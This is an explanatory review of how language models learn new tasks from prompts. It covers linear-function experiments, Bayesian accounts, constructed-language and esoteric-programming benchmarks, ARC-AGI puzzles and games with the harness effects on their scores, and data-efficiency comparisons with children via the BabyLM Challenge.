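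The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from about 16,000 training functions for eight coefficients to 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. A learner that needed a similar training function for every new one would need exponentially more as the number of coefficients rose. This is some of the best evidence that a greater variety of training functions gives a network more than extra functions to memorize.

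### Where the Bayesian account breaks down

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a language model uses the prompt to infer a hidden concept that the examples share. Their account is Bayesian, like Genewein and colleagues' weighted mixture, and the recall method works in the same way.

Below the threshold, this account fits Raventós and colleagues' networks well. Above it, the networks departed from the best Bayesian predictor for their training data. Compared with pure recall, they had a higher training loss but did much better on new functions. They generalised because training had not reached the lowest possible loss. This is a problem for the argument that prediction leads to general learning because the best predictor is a general learner. For a fixed set of training functions, the best predictor recalls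 those functions.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) defend the Bayesian account in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* by applying it to the training process. They treat training as a choice between a memorising method and a general one, based on how well each predicts and how complex it is. The memorising method becomes more complex with every task it stores, so with enough tasks the general method becomes the better choice. With only three adjustable numbers, their model predicted networks' outputs very closely on three kinds of task.

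It also explains why the ability to learn new tasks can fade. When trained on a moderate number of tasks, a network first learns the simple general method. As training continues, the memorising method's slightly better predictions outweigh its complexity, and the network switches to it, which is the reverse of grokking. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) finds that networks keep the general method for longer when the tasks are more varied. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) suggests that they never switch if the tasks are varied enough.

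Large language models depart from Bayesian inference in their uncertainty as well as in the drift of their forecasts. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) found that the uncertainty of the models they tested did not change with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires.

### Outside the range of training tasks

In Raventós and colleagues' experiment, the new functions came from the same broad distribution as the training functions. Networks do worse on new kinds of function. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a network on a mixture of straight lines and waves. From a few examples of either, the network could identify which it was and predict well. But when the examples came from the sum of a line and a wave, its predictions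 were erratic unless one of the two dominated.

Waves of unusual frequency gave a similar result. The training frequencies averaged 1, and fewer than 100 of about a billion training sequences had a frequency above 5 or below 0.01. The network handled waves that were fairly rare in training, but failed on those it had almost never seen. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also concludes that networks fit new examples with the kinds of function they learned in training, and tend to use whichever kind gives the lowest error.

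The sum of a line and a wave is a new combination of familiar parts. As with Zhao and colleagues' models, nothing in training required the network to learn that combination.

A network can still generalize beyond its training range if that range is wide enough. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, studied linear functions with ten coefficients. They treated each function's coefficients as an arrow of fixed length and trained each network only on functions whose arrows lay within a certain angle of a chosen direction. They then tested it on functions whose arrows pointed in any direction, including almost opposite to the chosen one.

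Networks trained on a narrow range of directions did well only within that range. Once the range reached about 120°, or about 135° with noisy outputs, networks did equally well in all directions. The best Bayesian predictor for the training data can't do well outside the training range, because it gives no weight to functions there.

The result is less dramatic than it sounds, because with ten coefficients about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of the chosen one, so the networks had only the last 6% left to cover. With three coefficients, however, only 75% of directions lie within 120°, and the change still came at about the same angle. A likely explanation is that "any linear function" is a simpler rule than "any linear function except those in this region", and when the region is small, learning to exclude it hardly improves the predictions.

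This kind of variety doesn't protect against every change. Goddard and colleagues point to other experiments in which networks failed because the inputs came from a new distribution, or because the test functions were at right angles to all the training functions. They also found that training functions covering a wide range were not enough if there were too few of them.

### Languages from a book

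A language model's prompt can contain much richer material than pairs of numbers. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) discusses a project in which researchers gave a version of Google's Gemini a grammar book for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with very little written material, and asked it to translate. A person could learn the rules from the book's explanations. A model might do that too, or it might rely on the example sentences.

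*Back to School* (2024) measures the effects of examples and grammatical rules separately by adding a word list, example sentences and a grammar book to the prompt in stages. For Gitksan, an indigenous language of Canada, the words and sentences raised the translation score from 14.3 to 25.2, and adding the grammar book raised it only to 25.7. For Chokwe, spoken in Angola, the words and sentences raised the score from 23.5 to 28.1, but adding the grammar book lowered it to 26.5. Very little of the improvement came from the rules stated in the grammar books.

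Newer models still rely heavily on languages they have already learned. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 21 constructed languages, such as Esperanto and Klingon. Some of these languages borrow their words from existing languages, while others invent them. A reader of English can guess much of the Interlingua sentence that begins "Tote le esseres human nasce libere", but nothing of its Kotava equivalent, which begins "Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf". When translating into English, the open-weight models (those anyone can download) averaged 35.2 for languages with borrowed words and 14.5 for languages with invented ones, on a scale that measures overlap with a correct translation.

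Adding dictionary entries to the prompt helped most when the words were unfamiliar. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, gained 9.8 points on languages with invented words and 5.1 on other languages. The model was using new information, though looking up words is the easiest part of learning a language.

Few of these tests include people. Lake and Baroni tested both people and a small network on invented grammars, and the network did about as well as the people, but only after training on many similar puzzles. Like the networks that learned linear functions, it had become good at learning new tasks of one kind.

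### Programming in Brainfuck

Programming languages make a cleaner test because a computer can check the answers. Brainfuck, which its designer made deliberately awkward, has only eight commands. They move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract 1, repeat a step, and read or print a character. To print "A", which is character number 65, a program can add 8 to a cell eight times and then add 1:

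`++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.`

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models 80 problems in Brainfuck and four other rare programming languages, with the language's full documentation in the prompt. The best models solved every problem in Python, but none solved more than 11.2% in any of the rare languages, even with error messages and up to five attempts. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the average by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The conference abstract concludes that in-context learning mostly activates what a model learned in training and is not "genuine learning".

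Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) used the same problems in four of the languages, but with a different harness that let the models write files, run programs without limit and submit up to three answers per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems GPT-5.4 solved in each language and the number of public GitHub projects in that language.

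| Language | GitHub projects | Documentation in the prompt | Coding harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5 | 98.8 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 100 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5 | 100 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 100 |

The earlier scores were therefore a poor measure of what GPT-5.4 could learn to do when it could experiment. They also made scarce training data look more important than it was. Five of the six models in the second study got their lowest or joint-lowest score on Brainfuck, even though it is by far the most common of the four languages. A language's awkwardness seems to be a bigger obstacle than its rarity, at least once a model can run its programs.

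In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest models often wrote a Python program to generate the code, and corrected that program when a test failed. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote the Brainfuck directly, but the 1,884-byte program failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test. When the researchers banned this method, GPT-5.4's score on Brainfuck fell from 79 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6's from 64 to 27. The ban made little difference in Whitespace and Shakespeare.

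The models had to know exactly what each Brainfuck command does to write a correct generator, though one could argue that they only turned Brainfuck into something they knew and never became familiar with it. A human programmer would probably take the same approach. GPT-5.4 also solved far more problems by hand in this harness than the five it had solved with five attempts at each. Opus 4.6 found a reusable method early on, and later problems took less work, so it was gaining skill as it went.

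A written description of the method did little to help weaker models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Sharma and colleagues instead gave Sonnet a small library of working Python helpers, which it had not been able to build itself, its Brainfuck score rose from 12 problems to 64.

Results are similar for practical languages. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) tested ways to get models to program in Cangjie, a new language. An agent that explored the documentation and tried out code did better than both a model with extra training on the language and one that received relevant passages automatically.

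Researchers can check how unfamiliar a language is to a model by first testing the model without documentation. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) did this with Form, a language for symbolic algebra. On two sets of problems, none of the models tested wrote a valid program. On a third set, with more general tasks, the best model completed 47%, so it already had some knowledge of Form.

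### How wide the class is

The threshold result counts against the idea that networks only store and look up cases. A network trained on about 33,000 linear functions learned a method that works for infinitely many others. Chollet can reply that the method covers only one family of functions, which the researchers chose. His stricter standard requires a task to be new to the network's developers as well, and a new linear function hardly is.

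Supporters of scale can point to how slowly the threshold rose. If the tasks in ordinary text behave the same way, a training set doesn't have to contain anything close to every task a model will be given. Raventós and colleagues are careful about this inference, because nobody knows how to divide text into tasks or count them. Supporters also have a reason for caution, because more data of the same kind made some networks worse at new tasks.

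A network trained on lines and waves learns both well but fails on their sum. This largely fits the view that all intelligence is specialised. People who hold that view would expect language models and humans also to learn some structures well and fail on others, though which structures would differ.

So all three sides can accept that varied training produces a learner that is general within some class, but they disagree about how wide that class can get. A learner with a variable modulus can adapt to a new clock from one example, but it is no use for learning Kalamang. The class for a language model is much wider, and running programs widens it further, because the model can then approach any rule it can express in Python. Running programs helps much less when the model has no way to test its ideas, as with a language known only from a book.

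## Puzzles and games with unknown rules: the ARC-AGI tests

The networks that learned linear functions or artificial grammars from a prompt had all practised on thousands of similar tasks. Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to make such practice less useful by giving every puzzle its own rule. The test, now called ARC-AGI, has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, runs the tests and a yearly competition.

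### A grid puzzle

In an ARC puzzle, the same rule turns the first coloured grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to draw the grid that results from applying that rule to a new one. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes puzzle 3dc255db, which has three pairs of "before" and "after" grids. A person might see the shapes in the "before" grids as spaceships with particles inside them at the exhaust end. In the "after" grids, the particles extend from the nose instead. To solve the puzzle, a person finds the ships in the new picture, works out which end of each is the nose, erases the particles and redraws them in front. A computer program receives only a table of numbers that stand for colours, so it also has to discover which cells make up a ship. The puzzle was still unsolved when the paper came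 out in June 2026.

The rules rely only on the basic grasp of objects, numbers and shapes that Chollet wanted people and machines to start with, so solving the puzzles doesn't require outside knowledge, such as facts about spaceships.

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), prints the whole prompt given to a model. The prompt says only that the model is playing a game, that the goal is to win and how to reply. The model has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

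One of the games, tu93, is a maze with nine levels. A player can learn how to get around by pressing a key and watching what moves, but the maze also contains guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, played the game in a set-up that let the model run code. Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols move. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Nine of the 13 people who tried tu93 finished it.

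The designers left out letters, digits, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". To check that each game was new, they treated two games as too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. This test applies the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity. They also required that random button presses win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they were less strict about the easy first levels.

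### Hidden tasks and human players

Each version has public tasks and hidden tasks for the official tests. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private games for the competition. To test a commercial model, the foundation has to send the semi-private games to the company that runs it, so there is a small risk of a leak. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so scores on the two sets are not comparable.

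When the games came out, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the human score as 100%, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. The figures for the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. On ARC-AGI-2, people collectively solved every puzzle, but the average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

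ARC-AGI-3 scores players on how few actions they need. Let $h$ be the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, and $a$ the number the system took. The score for the level is

$$\min\Big(1.15,\ \big(h/a\big)^2\Big)$$

The formula in the technical paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow a score of 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the median person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1/21 for the first to 6/21 for the last, so a system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking and running programs don't lower the score.

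The foundation at first compared systems with the second-best person on each level and capped each level's score at 100%. It later switched to the median person, because one lucky human run could set an unfair standard. It also raised the cap to 115%, so that a single poor level would no longer lower an otherwise excellent score so much. It estimates that the two changes together added half a percentage point to scores. That hardly matters for a score of 60%, but the best model scored only about half a percentage point at launch, so the earliest scores are hard to compare.

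### Five years of low scores, then o3

The first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying enormous numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did much worse. Chollet noted that they took four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2024). This was an awkward result for those who expected larger models and more text to produce general ability.

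Scores rose faster once systems adapted to each puzzle through test-time training. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition, largely because of this method. In October 2024, Knoop and Chollet argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning alone would not be enough and that systems would also need to search for programs.

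Two months later, on 20 December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes as 100 puzzles. With 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles. Chollet called the result a surprising step up in the ability to adapt to new tasks. But he also said that ARC-AGI-1 was about the simplest possible test of this ability, and that passing it "says rather little about how intelligent your system is" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

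ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with rules that combine several steps. People took about five minutes per puzzle, up from 30 seconds on the earlier test. In April, OpenAI's publicly released version of o3 scored 3% on the semi-private set at its medium setting. The year's best competition entry, from NVIDIA's NVARC team, reached 24.03% on the private set, according to ARC Prize (2025).

A year later, the top scores were much higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the results of 4 December 2026, four teams passed 85% on the private set, and the best system, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. These systems run on limited hardware, and the ARC Prize rules ban internet access, so they can't use the largest commercial models.

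### Nine months of ARC-AGI-3

The same change happened much faster with the games. The table shows percentage scores on the semi-private games in 2026. A harness is the software around a model that controls its inputs, memory and tools. The standard harness is built by the foundation and is the same for every model. A provider's harness uses the memory features that the developer built for its model.

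| Results from | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | |

In the separate offline competition, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize.

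With OpenAI's harness and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median excludes everyone who got stuck, which makes it harder to beat.

Leading language models tend to make little progress until they understand a game, and then play it about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, ARC Prize had instead thought that an AI system might finish a game but would need far more exploration than a person. That was true of the system that won a trial competition in August 2025 with a score of 12.58%. It trained a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, and then tried as many of them as it could.

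### How the systems find the rules

Each puzzle has only a few example pairs for test-time training, so teams usually make more by rotating, mirroring and recolouring the grids, which leaves most rules intact. This method reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1's private set in 2024. NVARC's 2025 entry combined it with advance training on a large number of artificial puzzles.

The newer systems more often write a program that states the rule. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. (Both scores come from the competition's public leaderboards, which show entrants how they are doing on hidden tasks.) It uses an open language model with 176 billion weights, which Frieder compressed to fit the permitted hardware. For a grid puzzle, it works like this:

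1. Several copies of the model start work independently, each in its own workspace.
2. Each copy writes a program that turns "before" grids into "after" grids, and tests it.
3. Another stage, the refiner, inspects these solutions and revises the proposed answers.

Testing gives the system feedback that a model answering directly doesn't get. If a program for the spaceship puzzle moves the particles to the wrong end, its output won't match the example pairs, and the copy can try again before it answers.

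In a game, there are no example pairs to test against, so the system has to gather its own evidence. It guesses at the rules, takes a short series of actions to test the guess, and records the result in files. These files contain confirmed rules, rejected guesses and any scripts worth reusing, and they remain available when the conversation gets too long for the model to read in full. The weights don't change in response to the test games, so everything the system learns about a game is in its files and its prompt.

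Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, use a similar method. Their harness, Schema, has a model decide which objects and quantities matter in a game, write the game's rules as a program, and check the program against everything that has happened so far. The model then tests plans inside the program, where mistakes don't use up actions in the game. Small models can work this way too. "The Duck", a Tufa Labs system in which a small open model plays by writing and running Python, won first place in an interim round of the competition that closed on 30 June (ARC Prize, 2026).

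Astra can play the games without running programs. In the foundation's tests, it kept compact notes in a shorthand it had made up. In the game s5i5, the player changes the length of coloured mechanisms by clicking on controls. One of Astra's notes, `rotate=(49,18)`, records which cell to click to rotate something. Another, `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, lists in order the planned changes to the mechanisms with colours 8 and 10. The notes are a structure in the sense used here, because a few lines account for many screens of 4,096 cells each.

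All these methods adapt at test time. According to the technical paper, language models without such adaptation still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Knoop and Chollet were therefore right that predicting text was not enough. They were partly right about programs, but they expected that program search would have to be added to deep learning, and in most of the best systems a neural network does the searching.

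*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network. AlexNot looks for a short program that reproduces the example pairs with few errors. It starts with candidate programs, keeps those that compress the examples best, varies them and repeats. It uses hand-written pattern detectors to help choose which changes to try. It is in effect a small, practical version of Solomonoff's method, limited to programs that its designers gave it the means to build.

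AlexNot solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with NVARC's network, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. Because anyone can study the public puzzles, AlexNot alone may score lower on hidden ones. Still, the result shows that search and a preference for short programs can solve some of these puzzles without any training data. Systems such as Frieder's score much higher, which suggests that a language model improves the choice of programs to try, though those systems also use far more computing power.

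### Learning a rule or having practised

High scores on hidden tasks don't show that the tasks met Chollet's stricter standard of being new to the system's developers. There is good evidence that the grid puzzles often didn't meet it. o3 was trained on the public puzzles, and the technical paper reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its written reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those numbers, although its prompt contained only the numbers and did not mention ARC.

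Knowing the colours doesn't help a model find a hidden puzzle's rule, but the foundation suspects that the practice went much further. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times. If the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, almost every hidden puzzle will then be close to something in the training data, and Chollet's hash table could succeed in the same way.

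The ARC-AGI-3 results are harder to explain this way, because developers have only 25 public games to work from and the hidden games mostly use other mechanics. A model can't learn from other games what a particular click does in a game it has never seen. Astra had to find that out by playing, and it did so in fewer actions than most of the people who succeeded. This is some of the strongest evidence so far that a system trained on data can quickly learn unfamiliar rules.

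A model could still have learned from practice how to approach games of this type, such as by trying each key once, looking for the object that moves and expecting later levels to combine earlier ideas. A developer could produce thousands of similar games for it to train on. The published scores can't rule this out for Astra, and a rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months is compatible with it. Such a model would resemble the networks that learned linear functions, which could learn any new task within one family but did badly outside it. Its family of tasks would be far larger, though, and would include games that people find hard.

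Practice may not be the whole explanation, because there are some signs that the ability extends beyond games like these. GPT-5.4 learned to program in Brainfuck once it could run its code, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ends. However, the game is a sequel, so the training data could include a great deal about how the original works.

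Counting actions also covers only part of what Chollet's formula requires, because it measures the experience a system gains during a game but not the knowledge it starts with. The designers tried to keep the prior knowledge of people and AI systems equal, but a maze with guards and patrols is easier for anyone who knows about video games, and a language model has read about more of them than any person has. Astra learned these games from less in-game experience than the median successful player, but it remains open whether it would do so with only that player's prior knowledge.

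### How much the harness did

On the same games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that Astra still scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness when its reasoning setting was "none", 34 points higher than at its highest setting with the standard harness.

OpenAI had explained such differences in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold only about 42 screens.

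OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the model's private reasoning and the other to replace the oldest text with a summary instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

OpenAI stands to benefit from this explanation, but an odd result in the foundation's own tests supports it. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and only 17.5% with low reasoning. A likely cause is that a model with no private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, whereas a model that reasons a little in private loses that reasoning at the next turn. At higher settings, the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss.

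The two settings contain no information about the games, and the people in the study could remember what they had been thinking, so a harness that lets the model remember its reasoning allows a fairer comparison with people. The foundation also has a reasonable case for the standard harness, which gives every model the same conditions. The foundation thinks that a truly general system should manage with whatever notes it chooses to keep. The foundation now publishes both scores.

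Memory can't account for all of Astra's improvement either. With the same kind of memory, GPT-5.6 Sol got 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra got 99.9% on the harder hidden ones. With the standard harness, Sol got 7.8% on the hidden games and Astra got 62.7%. Constantin rightly objects to the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. But her headline goes too far, since the better model made a large difference under both.

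Some harnesses supply much more than memory. Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games to 95.35%, from 13.3% with the standard harness. NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. People provided the method of learning here by instructing the models to write the rules as a program and test it. Zeng and colleagues also reran any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raises the average.

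A harness built by people who have studied the games can also contain strategies for those games. The foundation tested for this by hiring researchers to build harnesses around three public games and trying the harnesses on other games. In a version of one game, tr87, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, bp35, the model scored 0% with and without the harness. Part of the system's apparent ability to learn was its designers' knowledge of certain kinds of game, as in Chollet's example of an engineer who writes a program for an IQ test.

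This also makes the earliest results harder to interpret. In the spring of 2026, the foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* presented the foundation's findings as flaws in the models' reasoning. Some of the flaws were probably real, since later models did much better with the standard harness, but a model that loses its plans after every move will also seem to reason badly.

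### What the games leave out

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and it said before the results came in that a perfect score would not prove it. In every ARC-AGI-3 game, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and the player has a fixed goal that can be reached. Many real problems lack both features. A scientist may have to repeat a noisy measurement many times, and nobody designed the scientist's problem so that people could solve it within 20 minutes.

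Taking actions in the games also costs little, while reasoning about them is expensive. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra is more efficient than humans in the number of actions it takes to learn, but it costs far more per game.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test for an "invention gap" with tasks that can't be solved by applying known ideas. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, players have to discover the rules a designer chose, but those rules are built from things such as walls, patrols and rotations, which people and language models already have concepts for.

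## How much data machines need compared with people

GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than most of the people who finished them, but it had first trained on far more text than anyone could read. How much more data it had than a person depends on what counts as data. Researchers disagree about whether this gap shows that machines learn differently from people or only more slowly.

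### Words heard and words read

A child hears roughly 10 million words in the first two years, according to *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, estimate about 50 million by age five, and *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives about 100 million by age 13. These estimates don't fit one smooth curve, but they are roughly consistent in scale.

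The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its largest model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens, as it reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 25 trillion words. The last row of the table is a rough estimate for someone who reads two hours a day over 50 years and hears 10 million words a year.

| Person | Words heard or read | Words V4-Pro read for each of these |
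|---|---|---|
| Child of 2 | 10 million | 2,500,000 |
| Child of 5 | 50 million | 500,000 |
| Child of 13 | 100 million | 250,000 |
| Well-read adult | 1 billion | 25,000 |

Researchers often quote a much smaller ratio, such as the 1,000 to 10,000 given in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* repeats this range, but its own figures of 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 and 100 million words for a 13-year-old give a ratio of 150,000. The range is out of date because developers keep training models on more text. The ratio therefore measures how much text developers chose to use, which may be far more than a model needs to reach a given level of skill.

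### Sight, evolution and breadth

Children also learn from what they see and touch. If the eyes send the brain one megabyte a second, a child who is awake 12 hours a day will have received about 79 terabytes by age five. V4-Pro's training text comes to about 130 terabytes, at four bytes per token, so by this count the two amounts are close.

But most of what the eyes send is repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Children born blind also learn to talk, so sight can't explain how children learn language from so few words. Many models now train on images too. Moonshot's model in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), for example, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images.

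Another reply is that people inherit the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. But the genome limits how much they can inherit. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes, while V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights would take up 800 gigabytes even at four bits each. Evolution can't have given people anything like a model's store of facts, but it could have given them a very good learning method, including useful inductive biases about objects, faces and perhaps grammar.

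That would explain the gap, but the gap would matter just as much. If people evolved a better way to learn, current models lack it. People also learn programming and algebra from modest amounts of practice, and evolution can't have prepared them specifically for either.

The best reason to discount the ratio is that V4-Pro's 25 trillion words covered far more than one person learns, including medicine, law, many languages and a great deal of computer code. If the model had learned as much as 10,000 well-read adults with no knowledge in common, those adults would have needed 10 trillion words between them, and the ratio would fall to 2.5. Real adults share a lot of knowledge, so 2.5 is too low. And if a model needs more data than a child to learn one narrow thing, such as English grammar, the breadth of its training data doesn't explain the difference.

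### What the gap might show

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's version of the argument takes breadth of knowledge into account. He would be very surprised if a system trained on a thousandth as much human data soon matched current models on language tasks, even if it had to know only as much as would comfortably fit in its smaller training set. A thousandth of V4-Pro's data is about 25 billion words, still 25 times the figure for the well-read adult in the table.

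He thinks whatever lets people learn from so little also lets them come up with new ideas, so a system that learns inefficiently probably lacks the source of both. He isn't concerned that AI systems will run out of data before they can do research. He doesn't put great weight on the argument, though. A system that matched GPT-4 after reading less than ten times as much as a well-read adult would worry him but wouldn't convince him that general intelligence was close. Nor does he think that needing huge amounts of data proves it is far away.

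OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people. Poor generalisation is closely related to the need for more data, because a learner that draws more from each example needs fewer examples.

Supporters of scale can answer that almost nobody was trying to save data. Text was plentiful and computing power was expensive, so developers looked for methods that used computing power efficiently. Experiments that limit the data are a better test of what networks can do with it.

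### Training on a child's share of words

In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Since 2025, the rules have also limited training to about ten passes through the data.

BabyLM's main test of grammar, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score close to 90%, and people's combined judgements score 96%. Bazin and colleagues report that the best BabyLM model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. It learned to predict both the next word and words hidden in the middle of a sentence. GPT-2, an older design that predicts only the next word, scored 75% with 100 million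 words, so GPT-BERT did better with a tenth of the data.

These results show that a network can learn most of the grammar in this test from about as many words as a child hears. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. These results call for caution because ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words of practice, while a child hears most sentences once. Also, two-thirds of GPT-BERT's training data came from outside the BabyLM collection, including passages written by a larger language model.

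The small models do much worse on some constructions that children master early. To turn "The girl who is singing is happy" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front, giving "Is the girl who is singing happy?" Moving the first one gives the ungrammatical "Is the girl who singing is happy?" Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 networks barely beat chance at forming questions, and that increasing their training data from 10 to 50 million words didn't help. GPT-BERT might do better, since GPT-2 isn't the best design for small amounts of data. But two other kinds of network, trained on conversations with children, also failed to learn the right rule.

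Linguists have argued since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s that children could not learn such rules without some built-in knowledge of grammar. Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM has neither refuted nor confirmed this claim.

The challenge has also tested some of the advantages that children have over models. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* describes critics who stress that children learn through their bodies, in company and with immediate feedback. So far, imitations of these conditions have helped little:

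- **Speech to children.** GPT-2 networks trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children got the same BLiMP score as networks trained on as much of Wikipedia.
- **Pictures.** In 2024, no entry that learned from both pictures and text beat the organisers' own models. The only such entry in 2025 didn't either.
- **Feedback.** In 2025, the organisers had a larger model correct a GPT-2 network's writing as it learned. Its average score across the challenge's tests was 37.3, compared with 36.2 for a GPT-2 network that learned from text alone.

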